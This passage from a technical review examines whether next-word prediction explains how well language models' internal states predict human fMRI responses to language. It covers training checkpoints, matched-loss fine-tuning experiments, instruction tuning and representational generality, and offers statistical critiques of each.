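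The choice of sentences could also contribute to the levelling off, though it would not explain a fall. Part of what a model learns late in training may be how to follow a long text, which cannot help it predict brain responses to unconnected sentences.

Hosseini and colleagues (2024) asked how much training a model needs, and reported good brain scores after what their title calls "a developmentally realistic amount of training". According to AlKhamissi and colleagues, Hosseini's team tested two models at four checkpoints on Pereira2018. Hosseini's team used shuffled splits, so some of the improvement with training may come from the leak between neighbouring sentences. Four checkpoints are also too few to show where a brain score stops rising.

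AlKhamissi and colleagues followed the eight Pythia models through 34 checkpoints, from random weights to the end of training at about 300 billion tokens. The checkpoints are close together at first and 20 billion tokens apart later. They measured next-word loss on 1,000 documents of educational web text. They computed brain scores on five datasets, using ridge regression to predict brain responses from the 128 selected units and testing on held-out topics or stories. Three were the datasets from 2021. For the fourth, Tuckute, Fedorenko and colleagues had recorded brain responses to 1,000 varied sentences. The fifth came from five people who each listened to the same two stories.

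Brain scores stayed near the untrained level for the first 128 million tokens. They then climbed steeply, peaked at around 8 billion tokens (less than 3 percent of the way through training), and levelled off or declined slightly. Next-word loss tracked brain score closely up to about 2 billion tokens, but the correlation weakened over the rest of training.

The early rise seems to be related to language. On Pereira2018, the models' predictions of activity in the language network improved during training, while their predictions for an early visual area hardly changed. If training had just made the states easier for any regression to use, predictions for both regions should have improved.

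*Hierarchical Predictive Alignment in the Human Language Network* (Duan, Wang and Cai, 2026), a conference abstract, reports a different timetable for one of the same models, Pythia-410M. Across 31 checkpoints, perplexity on Wikipedia levelled off near 8 billion training tokens, but brain scores kept rising until about 100 billion. Prediction had made half of its total improvement by 512 million tokens, while brain scores needed eight times as many to make half of theirs.

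All three of Duan and colleagues' fMRI datasets also appear in the study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, so the difference in results probably comes from the analysis. Duan and colleagues chose the best layer for each brain region at each checkpoint, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues used 128 selected units. A layer has many more features than that, so it might keep getting better at predicting brain activity after the selected units have stopped improving. If so, the peak at 8 billion tokens applies to those units rather than to everything the model has learned.

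Timing also varied between brain regions and texts. Duan and colleagues classed 23 of 42 regions as late, including many frontal ones, and six as early. Brain scores followed perplexity most closely for the 1,000 varied sentences and least closely for the stories in Blank2014. They interpret the late regions as handling meaning over longer stretches of text. But language models predict brain activity least well on Blank2014, so noise could also explain the weaker relationship with perplexity there.

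### Why the link with loss weakens

AlKhamissi and colleagues argue that models at first predict words in a human-like way but later do so differently. Language models are better than people at guessing the next token, and from some point on they may be learning statistical patterns that people do not use. If so, further gains in prediction would not make a model more like the brain, and might make it less like the brain.

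The correlation could also weaken because late checkpoints have similar next-word loss, since most of the fall in loss happens early in training. When loss hardly varies between checkpoints, noise in the brain-prediction scores hides the relationship between the two, even if that relationship has not changed.

A standard formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two measures have a correlation r over the whole of training, and the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere. If the loss varies only u times as much among the late checkpoints, the correlation there becomes

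r_late = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.95 and u = 0.1, the late correlation is only 0.29, even though the relationship between prediction and brain score hasn't changed. To be significant, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 with 15 late checkpoints or 0.44 with 20, so a study would usually miss this one.

The brain scores are noisy enough for this to matter. AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested SmolLM2-360M, a model from another family, at 16 checkpoints spaced 250 billion tokens apart, up to 4 trillion. All 16 come long after the early rise. The next table shows each dataset's noise ceiling, as a correlation, and the lowest and highest brain scores relative to that ceiling.

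| Recordings | Noise ceiling | Brain scores over 16 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | 0.086 and 0.144 (two experiments) | 0.96 to 1.14 |
| Blank2014 | 0.178 | 0.06 to 0.26 |
| Fedorenko2016 | 0.222 | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| 1,000 varied sentences | 0.559 | 0.47 to 0.63 |
| Two stories | 0.181 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

On Fedorenko2016, the score fell from 0.75 to 0.55 between two neighbouring checkpoints, then rose to 0.68 at the next. A real change in what the model has learned is unlikely to reverse so quickly. The low ceilings magnify such swings. In the Pereira2018 experiment with a ceiling of 0.086, a change of 0.01 in the raw correlation moves the normalised score by about 0.12. Scores above 1 on Pereira2018 suggest that the ceiling is too low.

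SmolLM2's average brain score across the five datasets stayed between 0.47 and 0.54. Its correlation with the amount of training was about 0.23, which is far from significant with 16 checkpoints. These results are consistent with the model no longer changing in ways the recordings can detect. They show no sign of the steady decline one would expect if the model kept becoming less similar to the brain.

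If brain scores stop rising once a model predicts words better than people do, they should level off later in small Pythia models than in large ones, or not at all, because small models never predict as well. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the scores levelled off at about the same point in training regardless of model size. However, they did not measure how well people predict the same text, so it is unknown when each model began to predict it better than people do.

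The similarity of late checkpoints doesn't explain one of their results so easily. They measured how closely each model's word-by-word loss matched the time people spend reading each word, and this match declined as training went on. The decline suggests that something about the models' predictions becomes less human-like. In the later stages of training, however, the larger models showed a negative correlation between this match and brain score, meaning that the two tended to move in opposite directions. If the models' internal states were also becoming less human-like, brain scores should have fallen along with the match.

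The similarity of late checkpoints therefore seems the better explanation for most of the missing correlation with loss. It doesn't explain why brain scores stop rising. The models may already have learned what the recordings can reveal, or the 128 units may be too few to show further gains. The timing reported by Duan and colleagues supports the second possibility, but a conference abstract with a single model is weak evidence.

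The Pythia checkpoints would also allow a more informative comparison, between a large model early in training and a fully trained small model with the same next-word loss. If brain score depends on prediction alone, the two should score about the same when compared using the same number of features. If the large model scored higher, its size would matter apart from its effect on prediction. If the small model scored higher, the same would be true of its additional training.

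### Grammar or world knowledge

To see which abilities develop alongside the brain score, AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested each checkpoint on two collections of grammar tasks, such as choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, and on six tests of world knowledge and reasoning. Grammar scores rose early and levelled off at about 4 billion tokens, much like the brain scores, while knowledge and reasoning scores kept improving for much longer. In a regression, grammar scores predicted brain scores significantly better than knowledge and reasoning scores did. The researchers conclude that the language network mainly represents the structure of language.

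The regression on grammar did better than the other in all ten cross-validation folds. This gives p = 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, the smallest value this test can produce with ten folds. But the folds divide up the same checkpoints, so they are not ten independent experiments, and the evidence for a difference is weaker than the p-value makes it look.

The larger problem is that any ability that develops early and then levels off will track the brain score. Word meaning is the obvious candidate. A model probably learns that "dog" and "cat" are similar at about the same stage as it learns to make verbs agree with their subjects, and neither collection of tasks measures such similarities separately. The tests of world knowledge are also at a disadvantage, because models stay near chance on many of them while brain scores are rising fastest. AlKhamissi and colleagues left the three smallest models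 out of this comparison for that reason.

On Pereira2018, the experiments of Kauf, Tuckute and colleagues and of Hadidi and colleagues suggested that brain scores depend on word meaning rather than grammar. The results over training fit this if models learn grammar and word meaning together. To separate the two, researchers could test how well each checkpoint judges word similarity, and see whether those scores or the grammar scores follow the brain score more closely during the first few billion tokens.

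## Changing brain scores while holding next-word prediction constant

Larger models and later checkpoints differ from smaller and earlier ones in many ways besides next-word loss, so their higher brain scores could have several causes. Matched comparisons use two models that predict the next word equally well, so next-word prediction can't explain any difference in their brain scores.

Changing brain scores while holding next-word prediction constant tests whether prediction fully explains the differences in those scores, but doesn't measure how much it contributes. Similarly, two people of the same height can have different weights, which shows that weight depends on something besides height, but not that height is irrelevant.

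### What has to match

The two models need the same loss on the stimulus text, because models with equal loss on Wikipedia, for example, could have different losses on a novel.

Researchers also have to use the same amount of context to measure loss and to compute the internal states. If they measured loss with 1,000 words of context but computed the internal states with 20, the loss would be lower than the model's loss with the context used in the brain comparison.

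Longer state vectors and extra layers can raise a model's brain score by themselves. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, avoids this problem because it changes the model's weights but not the number of layers or the length of the state vectors.

No two models have exactly the same loss, so it helps to know how much a small mismatch affects brain scores. In the podcast data of Antonello, Vaidya and Huth, brain scores rose by about 15 percent as loss fell by 0.73, or roughly 2 percent per 0.1. This probably overstates the effect of prediction, because the models with lower loss were also larger. If two models differ by 0.1 in loss and by 10 percent in brain score, the mismatch in loss can therefore explain only a small part of the difference in brain score. Treating two models as matched when their losses don't differ significantly is a weaker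 criterion, because a test on little text can easily miss a real difference.

### Fine-tuning and scrambled words

In *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, Merlin and Toneva (2022) looked for an effect on brain scores that neither next-word prediction nor the meanings of individual words could explain. They used fMRI recordings of eight people reading a 5,176-word chapter of the first Harry Potter book, shown one word every half second over four runs. The models were GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and a compressed version of GPT-2.

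For each run in turn, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the text of the other three runs, then measured next-word loss and brain score on the run they had left out. Both measures used 20-word windows, so the context matched. The fine-tuned models predicted the held-out text better and tended to have higher brain scores, mostly in language areas, though the increase in brain scores was not statistically significant. Better prediction could explain the increase, but so could anything else the models learned from the chapter, such as who the characters are.

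To separate these explanations, Merlin and Toneva shuffled the words within each 20-word window before giving it to the model. A shuffled window contains the same words, so they assume it loses only the information that depends on word order and keeps all the information about individual words. Shuffling raised next-word loss and lowered the brain score.

The drop in brain score from shuffling, Δ, could have three parts: a loss of information about individual words (W), worse next-word prediction (P), and everything else (M), such as a loss of information about how words combine into phrases.

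Δ = W + P + M

Since the words stay the same, Merlin and Toneva set W to zero. They then subtract the original model's drop from the fine-tuned model's drop:

Δ_tuned − Δ_original = (P_tuned − P_original) + (M_tuned − M_original)

To remove the first bracket, they saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and picked the one where shuffling raised next-word loss about as much as it did for the original model. If equal rises in loss lower brain scores by equal amounts, P_tuned and P_original cancel out, and whatever remains must come from M.

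For example, shuffling might lower the original model's brain score from 0.060 to 0.050 and the fine-tuned model's from 0.066 to 0.053. The drops are 0.010 and 0.013, and the difference between them, 0.003, is the residual. On this reasoning, fine-tuning improved something that depends on word order but is not next-word prediction.

The match can only have been approximate, because Merlin and Toneva had only about four checkpoints to choose from for each model and run. They saved one checkpoint per training step, and fine-tuning took few steps. Three quarters of the chapter is about 3,900 words, or about 48 training sequences of 80 words each. With 32 sequences per batch and two passes through the text, that makes about four steps.

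In all three models, the residual was positive in two of the eight language regions that Merlin and Toneva examined. Earlier studies had linked one of these, the inferior frontal gyrus, to grammar and the other, the angular gyrus, to events that several words describe together. They suggest that fine-tuning improved how the models represent combinations of words.

The statistical evidence for this is weak. The residual in the inferior frontal gyrus had a p-value of 0.027, which was no longer significant after correction for testing eight regions. But the study had little chance of passing that correction, which requires a p-value below about 0.006 for the strongest result. With eight participants, the study's rank test can produce such a value only if all eight show a positive residual.

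The agreement between the three models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three are versions of GPT-2 and the researchers tested them on the same eight people and the same chapter. The residual also shrank as the models got larger. Merlin and Toneva attribute this to the small amount of fine-tuning text, from which a model that already predicted well could learn less.

### Does an equal rise in loss cost an equal amount of brain score?

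The subtraction works only if brain score falls in a straight line as loss rises. Suppose shuffling raises both models' losses by 1.0, from 3.6 to 4.6 for the original model and from 3.3 to 4.3 for the fine-tuned one. Perplexity is the exponential of loss, so it rises by about 63 for the original model but about 47 for the fine-tuned one.

Even if brain score depends only on prediction, the residual may not be zero. Whether it is zero depends on which measure of prediction the brain score follows.

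| Brain score is linear in | Change in the original model | Change in the fine-tuned model | Residual from prediction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.0 | 1.0 | Zero |
| Perplexity | 62.9 | 46.6 | Negative |
| Typical probability of the next word (1 / perplexity) | 0.0173 | 0.0233 | Positive |

In the last case, the fine-tuned model's brain score would drop 35 percent more than the original's. This larger drop would look exactly like an effect of word combinations, even though prediction was the only cause.

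Merlin and Toneva checked the assumption by correlating brain score with loss across their own models. The correlation had a strength of 0.61, compared with 0.67 for perplexity. If perplexity is the better measure, prediction alone would push the residual below zero, so a positive residual would be stronger evidence for some other cause. But the two correlations are too similar to show which measure is better, and they don't rule out a curve like the one in the last row. Merlin and Toneva could not repeat the analysis with equal gaps in perplexity because no stage of fine-tuning produced them.

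The assumption that shuffling leaves word-level information intact may also be wrong. A 20-word window covers ten seconds of reading, so shuffling can move a word more than nine seconds from when the participant saw it. The regression has separate weights for each delay, so if it used the shuffled order, it would model many words' effects at the wrong time. W would then be above zero, and probably larger for the fine-tuned model, which had learned more about the chapter's vocabulary. In that case, the residual could come from individual words.

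One comparison doesn't depend on the straight-line assumption. In the real data, unlike in the invented example, fine-tuning helped prediction more than shuffling hurt it. The fine-tuned model therefore had a lower next-word loss on shuffled text than the original model had on normal text, yet its brain score was lower. So next-word loss doesn't determine brain score by itself, though the mistimed words could again be part of the reason for the lower score.

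### Training that raises or lowers the brain score

Another approach is to train a model on something other than next-word prediction and see whether its brain score changes. In *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment*, Aw and Toneva used recordings from the same eight Harry Potter readers. They compared four models (BART, LED, BigBird and LongT5) with versions trained to summarise book chapters. The chapters averaged more than 5,000 words, the summaries were about 500 words, and none of the books was a Harry Potter novel.

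Brain scores were higher after summarisation training in all four pairs. The main score was how often the encoding model correctly identified which of two 40-second stretches a participant had been reading. Correlations gave the same result. Aw and Toneva reduced every state to ten numbers before fitting the regression, so the number of features can't explain the difference.

BigBird and LED got worse at predicting the chapter's words, BART did not change significantly, and LongT5 improved. So in three of the four pairs, the brain score rose without a significant improvement in prediction. BigBird and LED are more convincing than a pair with equal prediction would be, because correcting for their worse predictions would make the rise in brain score look larger.

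Aw and Toneva's measure of prediction is the weak point. They froze each model, added a new output layer, and trained that layer on three quarters of the chapter to fill in blanked-out words, which is a different task from next-word prediction. The new layer also had tens of millions of weights to learn from about 3,900 words. A poor result could mean only that the layer failed to extract the information from the model, as with the read-outs in the 2021 study.

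Aw and Toneva also tested other explanations for the gain. A version of BART that had learned to summarise news articles did not have a substantially higher brain score than the original, so practice at summarising is not enough. They trained the original models on the same books with a language-modelling objective, and report that familiarity with fiction does not explain the gain. The BigBird comparison is less clean than the others because the original BigBird had already learned to summarise patents.

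The gain appeared when the models had at least 20 words of context, but not when they had one to five. It was larger when the text mentioned characters than when it described emotions or movements. Aw and Toneva conclude that the models had gained a deeper understanding of the story. The data fit equally well with the more modest conclusion that a model has to keep track of the characters in a chapter to summarise it, and that readers keep track of them too.

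Some voxels became harder to predict after BigBird's training. Aw and Toneva suggest, but did not test, that these brain areas might help predict upcoming words, since BigBird had become worse at that.

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva later trained BERT, GPT-2 Small and a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters to predict brain activity badly while keeping their ability to predict words. Besides the Harry Potter data, they used brain recordings from six people reading 11 stories from a radio programme.

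Each model had two outputs during training, one for words and one for voxels. The training minimised

total loss = 0.1 × (loss on words) + 10 × (loss on voxels)

where the loss on voxels falls as the predictions of brain activity improve. The voxel output learned to predict brain activity as well as it could. But whenever it passed an adjustment back into the language model, a component called a gradient reversal layer flipped the sign of that adjustment. The model's own weights therefore changed in whichever direction made brain activity harder to predict.

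As a control, Merlin and Toneva trained other copies in the same way but shuffled the brain images, so there was no real link between text and brain activity to unlearn. They counted a pair of models, one trained against the brain and one control, as matched only if their losses on held-out text did not differ significantly and the model trained against the brain had a significantly lower brain score. For BERT and the Harry Potter readers, the pairs for six of the eight participants met both conditions.

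Training can therefore lower a brain score substantially with no detectable change in how well the model predicts words. This is more direct evidence than the shuffling experiment because it doesn't require subtracting one difference from another. However, a non-significant difference in loss doesn't rule out a small one. Merlin and Toneva also computed brain scores only from the last layer. Earlier layers, which often have the highest brain scores, may still contain information that predicts brain activity.

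They then tested the models on more than 200 language tasks, such as identifying parts of speech or working out which noun a pronoun refers to. The models trained to lower their brain scores did worse overall than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it just missed significance with the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055). GPT-2's results with the radio-story data were inconsistent, and the training had lowered brain scores less effectively there.

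Merlin and Toneva conclude that models need brain alignment to be good at language. But brain alignment could instead be a side effect of linguistic knowledge that does nothing for the model itself. A model's states predict brain activity partly because they contain information about grammar and word meaning. Training that removes whatever predicts the brain will remove some of that information, and the model will then do worse on tests of grammar and meaning.

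The controls may also have changed less than the models trained against the brain, since randomly ordered images give training no consistent direction. If so, some of the damage could come from the larger change in those models. A stronger control would remove something unrelated to language that is just as easy to decode from the models' internal states.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict the brain better. These models beat the controls on the language tasks in every combination of model and recordings, but they did not always beat the original models, which had no extra training. The controls may have been worse than the originals and so easier to beat.

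Models with nearly the same next-word loss on a text differed measurably in what their internal states contained about grammar and meaning. This is possible because the loss is a single average over all words, and many different sets of internal states can produce the same average.

### Worse prediction with the same brain score

The complementary experiment changes next-word loss while keeping the model's size constant. Data from *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing* allow this comparison, although Gao and colleagues designed the study to compare the effects of model size and instruction tuning. Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests or hold a conversation. Alpaca and Vicuna are instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA.

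Fifty people read five science articles in an fMRI scanner, one sentence at a time. Gao and colleagues measured the models' next-word loss on the same sentences. They used regression to predict brain activity from the models' attention weights, instead of the internal states that most other studies use. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier word when it computes the vector for the current one. Every layer has several attention heads, each with its own weights, and the regression used one feature from each head.

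The table shows GPT-2 Large and the LLaMA family. The brain scores are normalised correlations for the best layer.

| Model | Next-word loss | Brain score | Attention heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 5.268 | 0.458 | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4.876 | 0.500 | 32 |
| Alpaca 7B | 5.378 | 0.501 | 32 |
| Vicuna 7B | 5.256 | 0.492 | 32 |
| LLaMA 13B | 4.873 | 0.583 | 40 |
| Alpaca 13B | 5.399 | 0.579 | 40 |
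| Vicuna 13B | 5.781 | 0.576 | 40 |
| LLaMA 30B | 4.801 | 0.586 | 52 |
| LLaMA 65B | 4.805 | 0.624 | 64 |

Instruction tuning made the models worse at predicting these sentences but hardly changed their brain scores. Vicuna 13B had a loss 0.91 higher than LLaMA 13B, yet its brain score was only about 1 percent lower. At the rate found in the podcast data, a gap in loss that large would correspond to a difference of about 18 percent in brain score. That rate is a rough guide because it comes from internal states and other recordings, but the discrepancy is large.

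Brain scores rose with model size even where next-word prediction barely changed. LLaMA 7B and 13B had nearly identical next-word losses, but the larger model's brain score was 17 percent higher. Across the eight models in the LLaMA family, brain score correlated at about 0.86 with the number of attention heads and at only −0.21 with next-word loss.

LLaMA 7B and 13B are matched on next-word prediction but differ in size. The larger model had more heads and more layers (40 of each instead of 32), which could by itself raise its score. The gap also depends on how Gao and colleagues processed the attention weights. Before the main analysis, they removed simple patterns that all the models share, such as strong attention to the first word or the previous word. When they left these patterns in, the two models scored almost the same (0.667 and 0.671).

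The comparisons between models of the same size don't have this problem, and their result was the same either way. But instruction tuning barely changed the attention weights of most models, so brain scores based on those weights had to stay about the same too, however much the models' predictions changed. Vicuna 13B is the most informative case because its attention weights changed clearly more than the other models' did, and its brain score still hardly changed.

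Attention weights also carry different information from internal states. They show which earlier words a model draws on, but not what it takes from them. The study therefore can't rule out that instruction tuning changed how well the internal states predict brain activity. Some other groups have found higher brain scores after instruction tuning, while others found no gain from fine-tuning on most of the language tasks they tried.

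Training on conversations could raise a model's loss on ordinary sentences without changing its knowledge of language, because the model may predict a reply or an instruction where an article continues. Next-word loss would then be a poor measure of that knowledge, which is another reason it could fail to track brain scores.

In a second experiment, 26 people listened to 20 minutes of *The Little Prince* in Chinese. Gao and colleagues report that instruction tuning made no difference here either, but their results show a lower score for the tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model (0.174, compared with 0.199 for the original). The two versions of the 8-billion-parameter model both scored 0.158. The paper gives no next-word losses for these models, so it is unclear whether the tuned 70-billion-parameter model was also worse at predicting the next word.

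### Changes in one region that an average conceals

A model's average brain score could stay the same while its score rises in some regions and falls in others. Sourati, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems*, suggest that this may be why instruction tuning seemed to have no effect. They made six "expert" versions of a language model, five for sensory, spatial, numerical, social and abstract content and one for reasoning. They fine-tuned some experts on text from their domain and gave others only an instruction, such as to focus on social interactions and emotions.

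The researchers did this with three language models of 8 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of fMRI recordings, from three podcast listeners, 49 people who heard *The Little Prince*, and the ten readers in Pereira2018. They then asked whether each expert was best at predicting activity in the brain region that earlier research links to its domain.

Fine-tuning can make one expert better or worse in general, which would complicate the comparison. Sourati and colleagues therefore subtract the six experts' average score at each voxel from each expert's score. This removes whatever the six have in common, including how easy the voxel is to predict, but not a general advantage of one expert over the others. Suppose five experts score 0.100 everywhere and the sixth scores 0.106. The average is 0.101, so after the subtraction the sixth still scores higher everywhere (0.005 versus −0.001).

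The next step does remove this advantage. For each region, the researchers take an expert's average inside the region and subtract its average over the rest of the cortex. The sixth expert then gets 0.005 − 0.005 = 0, like all the others.

This cancels an advantage only if it is equally large everywhere. If a better model gained 0.012 in a region that is easy to predict and 0.006 elsewhere, some of its advantage would remain. The final measure largely corrects for this too. It ranks the six experts in each region and averages how far each region's own expert ranks above the chance level of 3.5. An expert that came first in all six regions would be 2.5 places above chance in its own region. But it would also push the other five down to an average rank of 4, half a place below chance, in each of their regions, and those five losses would cancel its gain.

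With this measure, the matching experts ranked above chance in all 18 combinations of language model, type of specialisation and recordings, and the result was significant in 12. They ranked 0.55 places above chance on average, but part of that comes from reporting the best layer and settings for each combination. When the researchers randomly reassigned the experts to regions and again chose the best layer and settings, the average was still 0.31. The differences in brain score are also tiny. Pooled over all participants, an expert's correlation in its own region was only about 0.001 higher than that of the other experts.

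Specialisation hardly changed the overall brain score. For the 49 listeners, LLaMA's average correlation rose by 0.1 percent with instructions and by 1.0 percent with fine-tuning, and neither change was significant. Fine-tuning on text with altered spelling or style changed the model's brain predictions much more, but not in the regions one would expect from the six domains. The content of the training therefore seems to matter, not just how much the training changes the model.

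The study still does not hold next-word prediction constant, because Sourati and colleagues did not match the fine-tuned experts on how well they predict the stories that participants heard or read. They did check that fine-tuning never raised perplexity on general text by more than 7 percent (a rise in loss of about 0.07). But each expert also predicted text from its own domain much better than the original model did, with perplexity 22 to 40 percent lower on average. A social expert may therefore predict conversations in a story especially well, which could explain why it predicts activity better in brain regions involved in thinking about other people.

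One of their checks makes it less likely that the matching expert's advantage comes from better prediction of passages about its domain. If it did, the advantage should have grown when they scored each region only at moments when the story was about that region's domain, but it did not. They also took the internal states from the end of the input. In the chat format, the model would begin its reply there, so these states reflect the start of an answer more than the next word of the story. Researchers could settle the question by measuring each expert's loss on the stories and testing whether its regional advantage remains among experts that predict the stories equally well.

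## Good prediction or generally useful features

The matched comparisons suggest that next-word loss alone does not determine a brain score, but they don't explain why models that predict words better so often have higher brain scores. Antonello and Huth propose a common cause. To predict words well, a language model has to learn features of language that are useful for many tasks, and a brain that understands language probably needs many of the same features. Next-word prediction would then be one of several ways to learn them. Antonello and Huth use "generality" to mean how useful a representation is across tasks, where a representation is any way of turning text into vectors, such as one layer of one model.

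### Three scores that rise together

Antonello and Huth collected 97 representations from 14 sources. The sources were three sets of word embeddings, three models that predict the next word (including GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium), two models that fill in blanks, four that label text with information such as parts of speech, and two that translate English into Mandarin or German. Many of the representations are different layers of the same network.

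The brain scores came from the five podcast listeners, using about five hours of stories per person for fitting. The researchers tested on a separate story that each person heard five times, so leakage between neighbouring moments could not raise the scores. They averaged the scores over the voxels in which at least 5 percent of the variance repeated across hearings.

To measure next-word prediction the same way for every representation, they fitted a linear regression from each one to the GloVe vector of the next word, then calculated a perplexity from the regression's predictions. They also calculated two transfer scores, which measure how well a representation can reproduce others.

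| Measure | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 0.847 |
| Transfer to the other representations | 0.864 |
| Transfer to an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

The correlation with next-word prediction is almost twice the 0.44 that Schrimpf and colleagues found in 2021. The correlation with general transfer was slightly higher still, but the difference was not significant.

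Since layers of one network resemble each other, the 97 representations may amount to only 14 independent observations, one per source. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.847 would then run from about 0.57 to 0.95. The correlation would still be clearly positive, but all three values in the table fall well inside that interval.

### How the transfer score works

The method comes from *Low-Dimensional Structure in the Space of Language Representations* (2021), by Antonello, Turek and colleagues. It has four steps:

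1. For each representation, a linear network compresses the GloVe vectors of a text into 20 numbers, then tries to reconstruct the representation from those 20 numbers. Training makes the network keep whatever information in GloVe is most relevant to that representation.
2. For each pair of representations, a second linear network tries to reconstruct one from the other's 20 numbers. With 97 representations, this takes 9,409 networks.
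3. The representations then compete in pairs to reconstruct each target on held-out sentences. If representation A gives a smaller error than B on 75 percent of the samples, A scores 0.75/0.25, or 3, against B, and B scores 1/3 against A.
4. Averaging over all targets and opponents gives each representation its general transfer score.

The limit of 20 numbers prevents a representation from doing better just because its vectors are longer. The brain scores have no such limit, since the regression uses the full vectors.

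The limit may also make the score miss much of what a contextual model adds. GloVe ignores context, so if the first network processes one word at a time, as the formulas suggest, the 20 numbers ignore it too. The score would then measure how general a representation's information about individual words is. The averaging also slightly favors uneven scores. A representation that scores 3 against one alternative and 1/3 against another averages 1.67, while one that scores 1 against both averages 1.

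In the 2021 study, researchers found that the relationships among language representations have a low-dimensional structure, meaning that a few dimensions can describe much of how the representations differ. When they mapped the main dimension onto the brain, it broadly matched the known order of language processing, from areas that handle sound to areas that handle meaning. If representations differ mainly along a few dimensions, one that does well on one language measure will tend to do well on many others, possibly including the brain score.

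### The correlation with German translation

Antonello and Huth based the German score only on the contests in which the target was an intermediate layer of the English-to-German model. The correlation of 0.780 would normally count as strong. Anyone who took such a correlation as evidence of the brain's goal would have to conclude that the listeners' brains process English to translate it into German, although none of the listeners spoke fluent German.

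Antonello and Huth chose the translation example because its conclusion is absurd. A translation model has to represent the grammar and meaning of an English sentence, and a representation that captures grammar and meaning will also predict brain activity. Neither translation nor brain activity has to cause the other. They compare this with a signal-processing method that estimates the frequencies in a signal by predicting each value from earlier ones. Prediction is a convenient way to estimate the frequencies, but estimating them is not a form of predictive coding.

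The German result doesn't rule out a causal role for next-word prediction. Defenders of prediction can reply that it correlates more strongly with brain scores than German translation does, and that people have a use for predicting words but not for translating everything they hear into German. The first point is weak because there are so few independent sources. The second is reasonable, but it relies on what people need to do with language, so the correlation with brain scores doesn't support it.

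### What a partial correlation could settle

An obvious next step is to ask whether next-word prediction still correlates with brain score among representations that transfer equally well. A partial correlation estimates this by removing from both measures whatever a straight-line relationship with the third can account for. With B for brain score, P for prediction and T for transfer, the formula is

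r(B, P given T) = (r_BP − r_BT · r_PT) / √((1 − r_BT²)(1 − r_PT²))

The formula requires the correlation between prediction and transfer. Antonello and Huth describe this correlation as high but give no figure, so the next table uses four assumed values.

| Assumed correlation between prediction and transfer | Prediction and brain score, controlling for transfer | Transfer and brain score, controlling for prediction |
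|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

At 0.90, both measures still have a moderate partial correlation with brain score, and transfer appears to matter somewhat more. With 97 independent representations, both correlations would be significant. With 14, neither would be, because a partial correlation would have to reach about 0.55 to be significant.

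Measurement error is a more serious problem, because more data would not remove it. Suppose one hidden quality of a representation accounts for all the correlation among its brain, prediction and transfer scores, and correlates with them at 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 respectively. Multiplying these values in pairs gives correlations of about 0.85 between brain score and prediction, 0.86 between brain score and transfer, and 0.90 between prediction and transfer. These are almost exactly the values behind the second row of the table.

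Partial correlations of about 0.32 and 0.44 would therefore appear even if both scores were related to the brain only through the hidden quality. Each score measures that quality imperfectly, so controlling for one does not remove all of the quality's influence on the other. Transfer has the higher partial correlation only because it is the slightly more accurate measure (0.96 compared with 0.94). If the accuracies were swapped, prediction would have the higher one.

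The hidden quality could be generality, or it could be a representation's real ability to predict words, which a linear regression onto GloVe vectors measures only roughly.

Even perfect measurements would leave open whether prediction training raises a model's brain score. Training a model to predict words may give it general features, which then raise the score. If so, controlling for generality would reduce the partial correlation between prediction and brain score to zero, even though prediction training was the original cause. A partial correlation near zero would therefore be evidence only against a direct link, in which information specific to the next word improves the fit to the brain.

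Any comparison of brain scores also assumes that the representation that fits best is the one most like the brain. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested this assumption for vision models by simulating people's judgments of which of three pictures was the odd one out. They used one of 20 models to produce the judgments, then refitted all 20. Even with 4.2 million judgments, the model that had produced them fit best less than 80 percent of the time. The rate for brain recordings could be quite different.

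### Later layers predict words better but fit the brain worse

Comparing layers within one model avoids some of these problems, because the layers share the same training and vector length. If brain activity reflects predictions of the next word, the layers that contain the most information about that word should fit brain activity best, other things being equal.

In GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, Antonello and Huth found that next-word prediction improved almost steadily from the first layer to the last, but brain scores peaked between 60 and 80 percent of the way through the model and then fell steeply. This middle-layer advantage is common enough that *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies partly to examine it.

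Predictive coding requires only that some areas of the cortex represent upcoming words, and an average over the whole cortex could still hide them. Antonello and Huth therefore used variance partitioning to compare GPT-2 Small's best layer, layer 9, with its last, layer 12. Layer 12 explained no significant variance beyond layer 9 anywhere in the cortex, while layer 9 explained some that layer 12 did not.

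Using both layers gave slightly worse predictions than using layer 9 alone, so the measured contribution of layer 12 was negative on average. This is a sign of overfitting, since two layers with four delays each require 6,144 weights per voxel. Banded ridge regression would reduce the overfitting and make a small contribution from layer 12 easier to detect.

The test also covers only what layer 12 adds. Layer 9 already contains a good deal of information about the next word, and most of the variance explained by either layer was explained by both. Some of that shared variance could come from brain activity related to prediction. The result makes it unlikely that fMRI responses closely follow the final, most word-specific stage of GPT-2's predictions, but it doesn't rule out a role for the predictive information in earlier layers.

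### Prediction as a goal of learning

Supporters of predictive coding can reply that the brain may learn language through prediction even if most language areas represent something else at any given moment. GPT-2 shows that this is possible. It was trained only to predict the next token, yet its middle layers contain features that transfer well to other tasks. A brain that learned this way could devote most of its activity to such features, and GPT-2's last layer would then add little to an encoding model.

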